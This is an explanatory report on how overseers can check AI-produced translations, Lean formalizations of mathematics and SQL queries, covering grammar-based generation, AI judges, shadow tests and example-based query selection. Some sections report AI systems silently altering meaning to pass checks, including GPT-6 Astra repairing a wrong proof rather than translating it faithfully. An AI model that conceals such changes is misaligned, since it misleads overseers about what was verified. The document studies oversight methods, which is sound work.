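GF works best with a *controlled language*, a part of ordinary language that a grammar defines exactly, usually for one subject. A European project called MOLTO tested several of these, including a tourist phrasebook, and most of the BLEU scores were above 80 out of 100. The reference texts were the system's own translations after human editors had corrected them, so a high score means that the editors changed little. Tests that use an independent human translation usually give much lower scores, and the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

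Real texts rarely keep to a controlled language. In a commercial project, a GF system translated Swedish descriptions of buildings, written by many people and containing typing errors and missing articles. The system used a grammar of meanings where it could and looser methods elsewhere. The table compares the system with Google Translate, whose output the editors corrected separately to make the comparison fair.

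| Language and method | Left unchanged by editors (%) | BLEU, GF | BLEU, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, grammar of meanings | 48 | 77 | 31 |
| Finnish, looser methods | 0 | 31 | 20 |
| German, grammar of meanings | 44 | 75 | 37 |
| German, looser methods | 0 | 33 | 34 |
| Spanish, grammar of meanings | 34 | 76 | 28 |
| Spanish, looser methods | 0 | 39 | 25 |

The overall results imply that the grammar of meanings, with about a thousand concepts, handled roughly 95% of the material. Google's system at the time was statistical, and a current system would do far better. The first column matters more to an overseer, because it shows that editors changed over half of the translations from the grammar of meanings, even though GF's developers regard generation from a tree as correct by construction. Many changes were probably matters of style, but the percentages don't separate those from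 errors of meaning.

A domain grammar for legal language needs a lot of detail. A GF lexicon for the EU's data protection law has 3,525 functions, and at least seven of them involve the English word "subject". One is for the person whose data a company holds, another is for a topic, and others are for phrases such as "subject to". Two have the same English wording, "be subject to X", but different German verbs. Every translation pair comes from the published versions of the law, so each has the support of an official translation.

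### Wider coverage and a weaker guarantee

Ordinary text is much harder to cover. In an early experiment, researchers converted a large collection of hand-analysed English sentences into GF trees. They could interpret over 90% of the parts, but only 5% of the sentences had complete translations, because a sentence has many parts and a single gap leaves its tree incomplete.

In 2015, GF entered the English–Finnish contest at WMT, the annual evaluation of machine translation. As Kolachina and Ranta (2015) describe in *GF Wide-coverage English-Finnish MT system for WMT 2015*, the parser found the most probable tree for each sentence, and the grammar generated Finnish from it. The full grammar could parse 560 of the test sentences, and the system translated the other 810 in pieces. GF's BLEU score was 4.7, or 4.8 after a statistical model of Finnish reordered the candidate translations. The best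 system in the contest scored 16.0.

Kolachina and Ranta had hoped that the reordering would correct word senses, such as "time" meaning duration versus "time" in "the first time". But the candidates differed mostly in punctuation and spelling, so reordering them could do little to correct word senses. Kolachina and Ranta also argue that BLEU undervalues a system like theirs when the reference is a fixed human translation, and nobody had adapted the grammar to the test material. Even so, their system scored far lower than the systems it was compared with, and those systems are now long out of date.

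GF extends its coverage with layers. If the grammar of meanings can't parse a sentence, the system tries the library's grammar of sentence structure. If that fails too, it splits the sentence into *chunks* (phrases or single words), translates each one separately and keeps them in their original order. It copies unknown words unchanged. *Interlingual Translation in the Grammatical Framework (GF)*, by Ranta, Angelov and colleagues, describes such a translator for fifteen languages that fits on a mobile phone.

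Each step down guarantees less. A tree for sentence structure still ensures grammatical output if the rules are sound, but it doesn't ensure the right meaning. Chunks ensure correct grammar only within each chunk. If the system treats "this yellow house" as three separate words, the Italian is "questo giallo casa", with the wrong word order and the wrong gender. If it recognizes "yellow house" as a unit, it produces "questo casa gialla", where only "questo" is wrong. Only a chunk that covers the whole phrase gives the correct "questa casa gialla". All three would produce the same English, "this yellow house".

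Copying unknown words is the riskiest step. If "once" were missing from the dictionary, the system would copy it unchanged into the Spanish dosage instruction, where it means "eleven", as in the earlier example of a concealed error. The English generated from the same tree would still be correct, so the mistake would be hidden even if no renderer repaired anything.

A later version uses a neural parser to find the sentence structure, converts the result into a GF tree and attaches any part it can't interpret as a loose modifier. It interpreted 96% of the parts of 1,000 English test sentences, a rate that leaves almost one uninterpreted part in a 20-word sentence on average. In "I have a change in plans next week", the grammar didn't recognize "next week" as an expression of time. The Swedish translation happened to be acceptable, but the Finnish one had the wrong case.

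The system puts square brackets around such parts in its output. An overseer could accept only sentences without brackets and send the rest to a bilingual reader, which would keep the stronger guarantee where it applies. The work this saved would depend on the text. In the customer review, the system handled only 6 of the 16 words and punctuation marks without the back-up rules.

### Language models that propose the content

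Large language models are good at interpreting free text, which grammars do badly, so a system can have a model propose the content and a grammar generate the wording. Ranta's current project, Informath, applies this to mathematics. A model translates the user's statement into a formal language, and a program converts the result into a GF tree. The grammar then generates the statement in English, French, German or Swedish, so the user can check the model's interpretation without reading the formal version.

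Grammars have a reputation for producing stilted prose, so Informath generates many versions of each statement, often thousands. It ranks them by features such as length, depth of structure and the number of ways to parse them, so that short and unambiguous versions come first. Ranta suggests that a language model could do the ranking instead. The rules give every version the same meaning, so a poor choice by the model could make the text clumsy but wouldn't change its meaning.

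Users add the vocabulary for their own field through entries such as "#1 divides #2", where the numbers stand for the two arguments. Informath checks that an entry has the right number and types of arguments. Swapping the two numbers would pass that check, because both arguments have the same type, and every sentence generated from the entry would then be backwards. Someone who reads only English might notice this in the English text, but couldn't if the mistake were in the Swedish entry.

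The same arrangement would suit safety instructions. A model could read an engineer's note and propose `Must Operator (Stop Engine)`, and the engineer would approve or reject the English sentence. If the model proposed `May` instead, the engineer could easily see the mistake in the English. Omissions would be harder to notice. If the note said to stop the engine before opening the guard and the grammar had no function for "before", the model would have to leave the condition out or report that it couldn't express it. If it left the condition out, the sentence would be fluent and grammatical in every language but missing a step.

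### Abstract Wikipedia

The largest current attempt to generate text from a shared representation is Abstract Wikipedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation has been developing since 2020. Volunteers write an article once in a language-independent form, and software generates it in each reader's language. The MacArthur Foundation's *A Path to a World Where Everyone Can Share in the Sum of All Knowledge* gives Swahili as an example of the need. Over 200 million people speak Swahili, but its Wikipedia is 0.25% the size of the English one and has 50 active editors.

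A beta version opened in late March 2026, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026, week 14*. In May, *Tech News 2026* named the Malayalam, Bengali, Dagbani, Arabic and Indonesian Wikipedias as possible pilots and asked whether they were interested. The facts come from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database, and the rules for turning them into sentences from Wikifunctions, a public library of functions that anyone can edit. Its code could call functions that fetch data from Wikidata only from September, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported, so basic parts of the system are still under construction. The bibliography of *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for Wikipedia, includes a study of how GF might generate the articles.

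Michael Falk, a researcher who studied the project's code, doubts that it can meet its goals. In *WikiLambda the Ultimate* (2026), e mln e and Bayer review his argument. He compares the project with earlier attempts at an ideal language. Many of those failed because language is hard to separate from symbolism, or because the new language took a lot of effort to learn and didn't bring the promised benefits. He objects that the project treats language as a container for content, whereas people also rely on metaphors and different ways of understanding the world. An earlier outside evaluation also found the project "at substantial risk of failure". Falk does credit the developers with making every step open to inspection and change.

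His objection matters less for a dosage or a town's population than for an article on a religion or a war. A more immediate difficulty is finding people to check the rules. An editor who reads only English can approve an abstract article, but its Dagbani version depends on rules that only Dagbani speakers can judge. They can check the rules without reading every article, which helps a small community. But a faulty rule will put the same mistake into every article that uses it until a speaker notices.

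## Formal mathematical statements and machine-checked proofs

In formal mathematics, a program can check the reasoning itself. If an AI system gives the overseer a Lean proof thousands of lines long, she can let the program check the proof and read only the theorem. But the theorem is also written in Lean, and the program can't check whether it is the one she asked for.

### What a proof kernel guarantees

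A Lean proof is an expression built from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems according to fixed rules. Lean's kernel checks that the expression follows the rules and that it proves the stated theorem. This check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a language model can guess at proofs and the kernel will reject the invalid ones.

In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. Nobody has to read all that code to trust the theorem. The theorem says that if *n* is a whole number above 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Anyone who can read this short statement in Lean can check that it matches the original. Formalizing a textbook is different because each of its hundreds of statements has to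 match. In May, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta describes the result as riddled with errors.

The kernel's guarantee has some conditions. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a finished file must not contain it. The file also must not add its own axioms, since one false axiom makes everything provable. The kernel could also have a bug, which is a reason to recheck a proof with a second kernel. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's blog post, examines an earlier OpenAI release of ten results against such conditions. The main files contained no `sorry` and no added axioms, and the release included what others need to recheck the proofs with an independent kernel.

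Those checks can't detect an error in translating prose into Lean. According to the blog post, such an error causes no visible failure and leaves "a theorem that is true and off target".

### One theorem in three versions

The extreme value theorem, which students meet in a first course on analysis, states that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a largest value somewhere in the set. A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both ends. In Lean, the theorem could look like this:

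```
theorem evt (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first line introduces the set and the function, and the second lists the three conditions. The last line is the conclusion that there is a point *x* in *K* such that, for every *y* in *K*, *f*(*y*) is at most *f*(*x*).

`hne` would be easy to leave out, because many textbooks state the theorem for an interval from *a* to *b*, which is not empty, and so never mention the condition. But the empty set is compact and contains no *x*, so the statement is false without `hne`.

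A third version keeps all the conditions and swaps the two halves of the conclusion:

```
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The statement now says only that for each *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as high, and choosing *x* = *y* always works. The proof takes one line and uses neither continuity nor compactness. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* on the open interval from 0 to 1 satisfies this conclusion, although it has no largest value there.

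| | Faithful | No `hne` | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True? | Yes | No | Yes, trivially |
| Compiles with `sorry` as its proof? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can have a complete proof? | Yes | No | Yes |

An AI system that has to deliver a complete proof will never find one for the false version, so someone will probably notice the problem. The swapped version is the more dangerous mistake because it is true, so the system will prove it at once.

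### Compilation and comparison with a reference

The easiest test of a formal statement is whether it compiles. If `sorry` stands in for the proof, compiling shows only that the symbols fit together. The test causes few false rejections, because code that doesn't compile is unusable, but its weakness is that it can pass statements that should be rejected.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how large that weakness is. They had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. The best system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library, get a draft from a specialized model and read the compiler's error messages. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the statements passed a stricter test, described below.

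The error messages contributed to the problem. When GPT-5.2 worked without tools, 54 of its translations compiled and the stricter test rejected 9 of those. With error messages as its only tool, 203 compiled and the test rejected 76. It got far more statements right, but it also "repaired" many others into valid code with a different meaning. Translations that took long work with the compiler usually failed the test, which accepted only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps, compared with 82.9% of those that took one or two.

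If someone has already written a correct formal version, Lean can try to prove that it and the new statement imply each other. The version without `hne` fails this test, because a true statement can't imply a false one. The swapped version can pass, because any two true statements imply each other. A prover can ignore the first and prove the second from scratch, so by this standard even 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to the extreme value theorem.

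An equivalence test therefore has to restrict the proofs it allows. Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from, and they limited the search. They tried this on 183 pairs of translations that the stricter test had accepted; an expert had also approved one translation in each pair. Lean proved 113 pairs equivalent and left 70 undecided. It proved all 46 pairs whose translations were written in essentially the same way, but only 67 of the other 137. A failed search is weak evidence of an error, and rejecting every translation for which the search fails would discard many good statements.

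A new theorem usually has no reference formalization to compare the translation with. If the overseer had a correct formal version that she trusted, she wouldn't need the translation.

### Back into prose

Translating the Lean statement into English needs no reference, and an overseer who doesn't know Lean can read the result. It can go wrong in the same way as a back-translation from Spanish. A language model that recognizes the extreme value theorem might render the swapped version as "*f* reaches its largest value on *K*", which conceals the error. A rule-based renderer such as Ranta's Informath would keep the two halves in the same order as in the Lean statement, but the overseer would still have to notice that "for every *y* there is an *x*" differs from "there is an *x* such that for every *y*". The overseer might also reject a correct formal statement, because these often sound strange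 in English.

Even a perfect English rendering of a formal statement can hide some errors. One textbook statement in *Beyond Compilation* says that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's Lean version had the same conditions and conclusion, and a literal English rendering would match the original almost word for word. But the Lean statement is false, because Mathlib, Lean's main library, assigns the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has no inverse in the usual sense. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

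### AI judges

In the stricter test in *Beyond Compilation*, two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each compare the textbook's statement with the Lean version and grade the match from 0 to 10. A translation passes if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9.

To check the test, Zhang and colleagues had three people grade 59 translations without seeing the judges' grades. The translations came from Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that wasn't one of the eight. The majority of reviewers agreed with 44 of the test's 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections, or 54 of the 59 results overall. So the test seldom accepts a wrong statement, but it does reject some good ones. In one case, Gemini gave a 5 to a translation about contractible spaces (shapes that can shrink to a point) that every reviewer who graded it accepted.

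The second judge, Gemini, contributed little, accepting all but 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this agreement as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

The same three people also reviewed all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the test, and found that 54 were wrong and 13 were faithful. Real errors therefore account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the agent's compile rate and its pass rate.

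For the other seven systems, two newer models reviewed the rejections instead of people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 classified each one using Lean, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. On rejections that people had already labelled, the two models found 47 of 57 real errors. They judged 78–100% of the gap to be real for six of the seven systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with one real error among three rejections. All seven systems had smaller gaps than the agent, from 1.3 to 21.2 points, but that doesn't make them more reliable. GPT-5.2 without tools had a gap of only 4 points because most of its translations didn't compile.

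The results changed when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two models released after the judge. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each and rejected 54 compiled translations across the two. The review found real errors in 4 of the 54. It attributed 32 rejections to the judge alone, 11 to textbook statements that were false or unclear, and 7 to one or the other. GPT-5.2 once gave a 10 and a 2 to essentially identical translations. Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, so the count of 4 should be treated with some caution. But Lean proved the translations equivalent in nine pairs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

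This could have happened without the judge getting worse, because most alerts are false when errors are rare, as with Oksanen's checker on careful human translations. For a judge that accepts 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of right ones, 79% of rejections are real errors if 30% of the compiled statements are wrong, but only 8% are if 1% are wrong. An overseer who keeps an old judge while the producers improve will spend more and more of her time on false rejections.

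### Theorems that a correct statement must imply

A programmer tests a program by running it on cases where she knows the answer. A theorem's statement can be tested in a similar way, because a correct statement has known consequences.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *ShadowBench* on this idea. For each of 178 problems at postgraduate or research level, they prepared a set of *shadows*, smaller theorems that each follow from the intended theorem and that together imply it. If *T* is the intended theorem and *S*₁ to *Sₙ* are its shadows, then

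*T* ⇔ *S*₁ ∧ *S*₂ ∧ … ∧ *Sₙ*,

where ∧ means "and". An AI system's statement passes if it comes with a valid proof, implies every shadow and follows from all the shadows together.

Suppose the intended theorem is that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a largest and a smallest value. One shadow covers the largest value and the other the smallest. A statement about the largest value alone fails because it doesn't lead to the second shadow. A statement that applies only to intervals also fails, because the shadows cover all compact sets. If a statement adds a further claim, such as that the function is uniformly continuous, it fails the check in the other direction because the shadows don't lead to that claim.

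These checks could have the same problem as the equivalence test, since the shadows are true and a strong enough prover could prove them without using the formal statement. ShadowBench reduces that risk by using proofs prepared in advance, most of them a single step, which leaves little room for a different proof.

The best system tested, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with an added set of Lean tools, produced a statement and proof that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% passed the shadow test. These figures aren't comparable with those in *Beyond Compilation*, because the problems are harder than its textbook statements and the system also had to supply proofs. On the outputs of six systems, the shadow test agreed with expert judgements 98.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for proving equivalence to a single reference. Compilation agreed only 17.8% of the time because so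 many of the compiled statements were wrong.

Preparing the shadows took about ten minutes per problem, but only because they could be derived from an existing, correct formal version. If that version is wrong, the shadows will be wrong too, which is why Han and colleagues withdrew one problem. They also keep the shadows secret so that developers can't train systems to pass them. The test is therefore better suited to rating AI systems than to checking a new theorem.

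In *The Faithfulness Gap*, a workshop paper, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) try to check formal statements without a reference. A language model reads the prose and writes *probes*, which are claims that a correct formal statement either should or should not imply. To make the probes better at exposing errors, a program first damages the original statement in a known way, for example by swapping quantifiers or dropping a condition, and the model looks for consequences of one version that don't follow from the other. If each probe has a chance α of exposing an error and the probes are independent, all *k* of them miss it with probability (1 − α)*ᵏ*. For the hardest of their four types of error, they estimate α at 0.31, so ten probes would miss about 2% of such errors.

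The paper reports that the method caught 89.6% of wrong statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of correct ones, while an AI judge caught 63.3% of wrong statements. There is reason to doubt these figures, because the paper defines the errors as ones that leave the statement well-formed, yet credits an ordinary compilation check with catching 41.2% of them.

The procedure's logic also limits which errors it can catch. The version of the extreme value theorem without `hne` is easy to catch because it is false, and a false statement implies everything, including the probes it shouldn't. But the published procedure flags a missing consequence only if Lean refutes the implication, and Lean can't refute an implication between two true statements. Taken literally, the procedure can never flag the swapped version, which is true. Its success with such errors must depend on something else, perhaps how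 it counts searches that time out.

One way around this is to drop the conditions and compare only the conclusions, for any set and any function. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* on the interval without its endpoints then shows that the swapped conclusion differs from the right one.

### When the definitions can be wrong too

So far, the three versions have used only Mathlib's definitions, which many people have checked. A longer project adds its own, and an error can move into them:

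```
def HasMax (f : ℝ → ℝ) (K : Set ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

A theorem that ends in `HasMax f K` now looks correct, but it is the swapped version under another name. Every later theorem that uses `HasMax` has the same fault. An overseer must therefore read the theorem, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on down to a library she trusts.

The prose can also omit information needed to translate it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a statement from a linear algebra textbook about a vector space *V*. The book explains earlier that its vector spaces may use either real or complex numbers, but the reference translation in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark, covered only complex numbers. Experts corrected it years later. Until then, a test that compared new translations with ProofNet's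 reference would have favoured those with the same mistake.

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 460 pairs of prose and Lean statements, together with the surrounding definitions and conventions. Four experts linked each phrase to the matching code and marked the links that were wrong. Eight AI models then attempted the same task. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding errors, scoring 47.8% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. The marking is strict, since a model loses credit for selecting too long a phrase. But Astra found every error in only 34.3% of the faulty pairs, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. It missed most of the errors that involved the surrounding definitions and conventions.

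In a second test, Feng and colleagues removed the textbook's context, which left too little information to tell whether the Lean version was right for 85 of the 146 pairs. The best model recognized this in 28.2% of those cases and otherwise usually gave a definite verdict. An overseer who shows an AI judge a theorem without the surrounding chapter may therefore get a confident answer that is actually a guess.

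Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the difficulty has no general solution. They relate ambiguities in mathematical prose to known unsolvable problems and conclude that resolving every such ambiguity is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). This rules out a program that handles every possible text, but it doesn't show how often the difficulty arises in ordinary theorems, most of which probably don't require solving anything that hard.

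### A correct theorem with a different proof

Sometimes the output is a prose proof that is too long or too hard for the overseer to follow, and a Lean version serves as the intermediate form. Lean's kernel checks only the Lean proof, but the overseer may assume that the prose proof has been checked too.

Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of the danger. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorized the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong, and Astra, as the renderer, concealed the error by repairing it.

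Such repairs are to be expected if the system's only goal is a proof that Lean accepts. The system can revise its translation until Lean accepts it, and it gets no reward for staying close to the original. If the original argument is wrong, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system has to find another proof to succeed.

The main case in the paper by Bastounis and colleagues is OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a long paper in September 2026 together with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two, with Astra's help and by hand. One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls a function using four additional derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the pressure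 by a different argument.

They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version if its statement is right, but that isn't enough for a mathematician who wants to learn the method or reuse one of the paper's estimates, because nobody has formally checked those.

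Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into prose wouldn't be enough either. Someone would have to check that the new prose matches the Lean, and then that its reasoning matches the original paper's.

*FaithSieve*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), tries to tie Lean more closely to the written argument. It breaks a proof into small steps and turns the suspicious ones into separate claims. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then to *c*, Lean has to check both steps, since a direct proof of *c* from *a* could skip a mistake about *b*. The system then writes each claim in Lean and scores how faithful the translation is:

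faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall match

All of these run from 0 to 1. Lean's result counts as evidence only if the translation is faithful enough.

With GPT-5.4 as its language model, FaithSieve correctly identified the first error, or found that there was none, in 81.43% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from reading the proof in smaller pieces.

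An AI judge assigns the faithfulness score, and averaging can hide an omission that makes a statement false. If a statement of the extreme value theorem omitted one of the three conditions and the judge found nothing else wrong, the false statement would still score √(2/3), or about 0.82. Wang and colleagues guard against this with separate limits for critical parts, but these work only if the judge recognizes that the missing condition is critical.

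### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

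Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, while Quanta reports about a third. Coverage also seems to vary by field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the number theory manuscripts and found that seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof.

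Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A kernel would have rejected a faithful translation of the argument with the sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the more than half that lack Lean verification, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

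For the results that do have Lean proofs, the remaining question is whether the formal statements match the manuscripts. Press reports on the release give the number of formalizations but not who compared them with the prose. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel had advised AI companies to publish such results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power, and avoid turning results into marketing. The advice, as reported there, does not cover checking the Lean statements against the prose.

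OpenAI's earlier release of ten results made that comparison easier. A file listed twelve main results, with each Lean theorem's exact name, its location and the axioms it used, so a specialist had twelve statements to read. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to formalize the proofs and that it took responsibility for their correctness. If each of the 372 families in the October release has one main result, 42% comes to about 156 statements. That number is manageable, but each statement needs a reader who knows both the field and Lean.

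Settling the formal statement before the AI system starts is safer. In Lean Eval, a benchmark on Lean's package site, people write each problem's formal statement, and a program called Comparator accepts a solution only if it proves that statement. The AI system supplies the proof and cannot change the theorem. Experts still have to get the statement right, but they do it once, without pressure to make a particular proof work.

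This approach works only if someone has already stated the problem. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the October questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed those problems itself. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If they are right, no person had a statement in mind beforehand, so a reader can compare the Lean code only with the model's own prose.

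## Judging programs by their results and step descriptions

Most office managers can't read a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, but they can run it and look at the result. The result alone rarely shows whether the query is correct, because a list of 400 customers looks the same whether it is right or slightly wrong. Managers can check the query more easily if the system runs it on a tiny database chosen to expose mistakes, or if it describes each step in plain English and shows the rows left after that step.

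### Choosing a result instead of a query

Suppose a shop manager asks, "Which customers have placed at least two orders?" The AI system comes up with two candidate queries:

```
SELECT customer FROM orders GROUP BY customer HAVING COUNT(*) > 2
SELECT customer FROM orders GROUP BY customer HAVING COUNT(*) >= 2
```

They differ by a single character, and the manager can't tell which is right. So the system runs both on a small invented database.

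| Customer | Orders placed | Listed by `> 2` | Listed by `>= 2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | No | No |
| Ben | 2 | No | Yes |
| Cara | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The manager sees the orders and two possible answers, "Cara" and "Ben and Cara". Ben has two orders, so she picks "Ben and Cara", which favours the second query. Without Ben in the data, both queries would have returned Cara, and her answer could not have helped choose between them.

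Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, which they called APEL, in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. Earlier researchers had also asked non-programmers to choose between results, but they used only single tables and did not try to keep the examples simple.

Such examples can expose errors that even programmers overlook. Zhong and colleagues discuss a query meant to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. It lists the first names of cat owners and those of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If the database contains an Alice Jones with a dog and an Alice Smith with a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets.

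### Expected information gain

The system needs a rule for finding a database as useful as the one with Ben in it. It starts with a probability *p*(*s*) that each candidate query *s* is the right one. After the person gives an answer *r* about a database *i*, Bayes' theorem updates the probabilities:

*p*(*s* | *r*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × *p*(*r* | *s*(*i*))

Here *s*(*i*) is the result of running *s* on *i*. The last factor is the probability that the person would answer *r* if *s*(*i*) were correct. People make mistakes, so an answer makes some candidates less likely without ruling them out.

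The system measures its remaining uncertainty by the entropy, H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*). This is zero when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The *expected information gain* of a database is the amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy on average:

IG(*i*) = H(*p*) − E[H(*p* after the answer)]

The average weights each answer the person might give by its probability. The system looks for the database of at most 30 rows with the highest gain, and it breaks ties by choosing the smaller database.

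In the shop example, suppose the system gives `> 2` a probability of 60% and `>= 2` a probability of 40%, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. A database without Ben has a gain of zero. If the database includes Ben, an answer from a manager who never made mistakes would remove all 0.97 bits. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that people answer correctly with a probability of 70% and otherwise pick at random. With two options, they would pick the right one 85% of the time.

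If the manager picks "Ben and Cara", the weight of `>= 2` becomes 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 and the weight of `> 2` becomes 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Dividing each by their sum gives 79% and 21%. If she had picked "Cara", `> 2` would have risen to 89%. The entropy averaged over her two possible answers is 0.59 bits, so the expected gain is 0.38 bits. If a colleague independently picks "Ben and Cara" too, the probability of `>= 2` rises from 79% to 96%.

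To find a good database, the system generates many large random ones and keeps the most informative. It then removes 5% of the rows at a time, trying a different 5% if the removal makes the database less informative. The search can take several minutes and may not find the best database. The system copies most values from a real sample because invented data confused people, for instance by placing the United States in Asia.

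### Eleven students and 240 questions

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 240 questions from Spider, a collection of English questions for which database experts had written SQL queries. For each question, OpenAI's Codex model generated thousands of queries. The system grouped those that gave the same results on 1,000 random databases, kept the 16 largest groups and used their relative sizes as starting probabilities.

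Eleven university students without a computer science degree or any experience of SQL watched a 12-minute tutorial. For each question, they saw up to three databases and, for each database, chose from up to six results or "none of the above". These databases averaged 8 records, compared with 33,295 in Spider's own sample databases, which the researchers used for comparison in a simulation. An average of about 2.5 students saw each question, and the system combined their answers, giving more weight to students it estimated to be more reliable.

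The table gives the percentage of correct queries by question difficulty. The last row shows the highest score the students could have reached.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most frequent query | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| Query chosen through the students' answers | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Original expert query | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Correct query among the 16 candidates | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

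The students matched the experts overall, though they did worse on easy questions and better on hard ones. The experts had worked without suggestions from Codex, and the standard of correctness may also have favoured the students slightly. Two of the researchers set that standard by answering the questions with their own tool and correcting 61 of the 240 expert queries. Errors that small databases didn't expose could have remained in the standard. However, Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections, and some of the experts' mistakes are obvious from an example. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert query returned only one name even if several people shared the lowest age.

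The 75% also depended on combining several people's answers. Individual students picked the right result 72% of the time, and a simpler method using one randomly chosen student's answers got 67% of the queries right. The shop manager would usually be checking her query alone, so 67% may be the better guide. But she knows what she meant, while the students had to interpret other people's questions, such as how many friends Kyle has when the database contains two Kyles. They also had to do some tedious arithmetic, and some found the work so boring that they wouldn't want to do it again.

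### Faults that every candidate shares

Examples can only separate the candidates. Suppose the manager doesn't want to count cancelled orders, but both of her candidate queries count them. The system has no reason to put a cancelled order in the database, because it wouldn't help to choose between the two. After she and her colleague pick "Ben and Cara", the probability of `>= 2` reaches 96%, but that probability is conditional on one of the candidates being right, and the query still counts cancelled orders.

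"None of the above" helps only if the database exposes the shared fault. In the experiment, the correct query was missing from the list for 12% of the questions and for 31% of the extra-hard ones. A longer list helps little. On the larger set of questions from which the 240 came, doubling the list from 16 to 32 candidates raised the share of questions whose list included the original expert query only from 94% to 95%.

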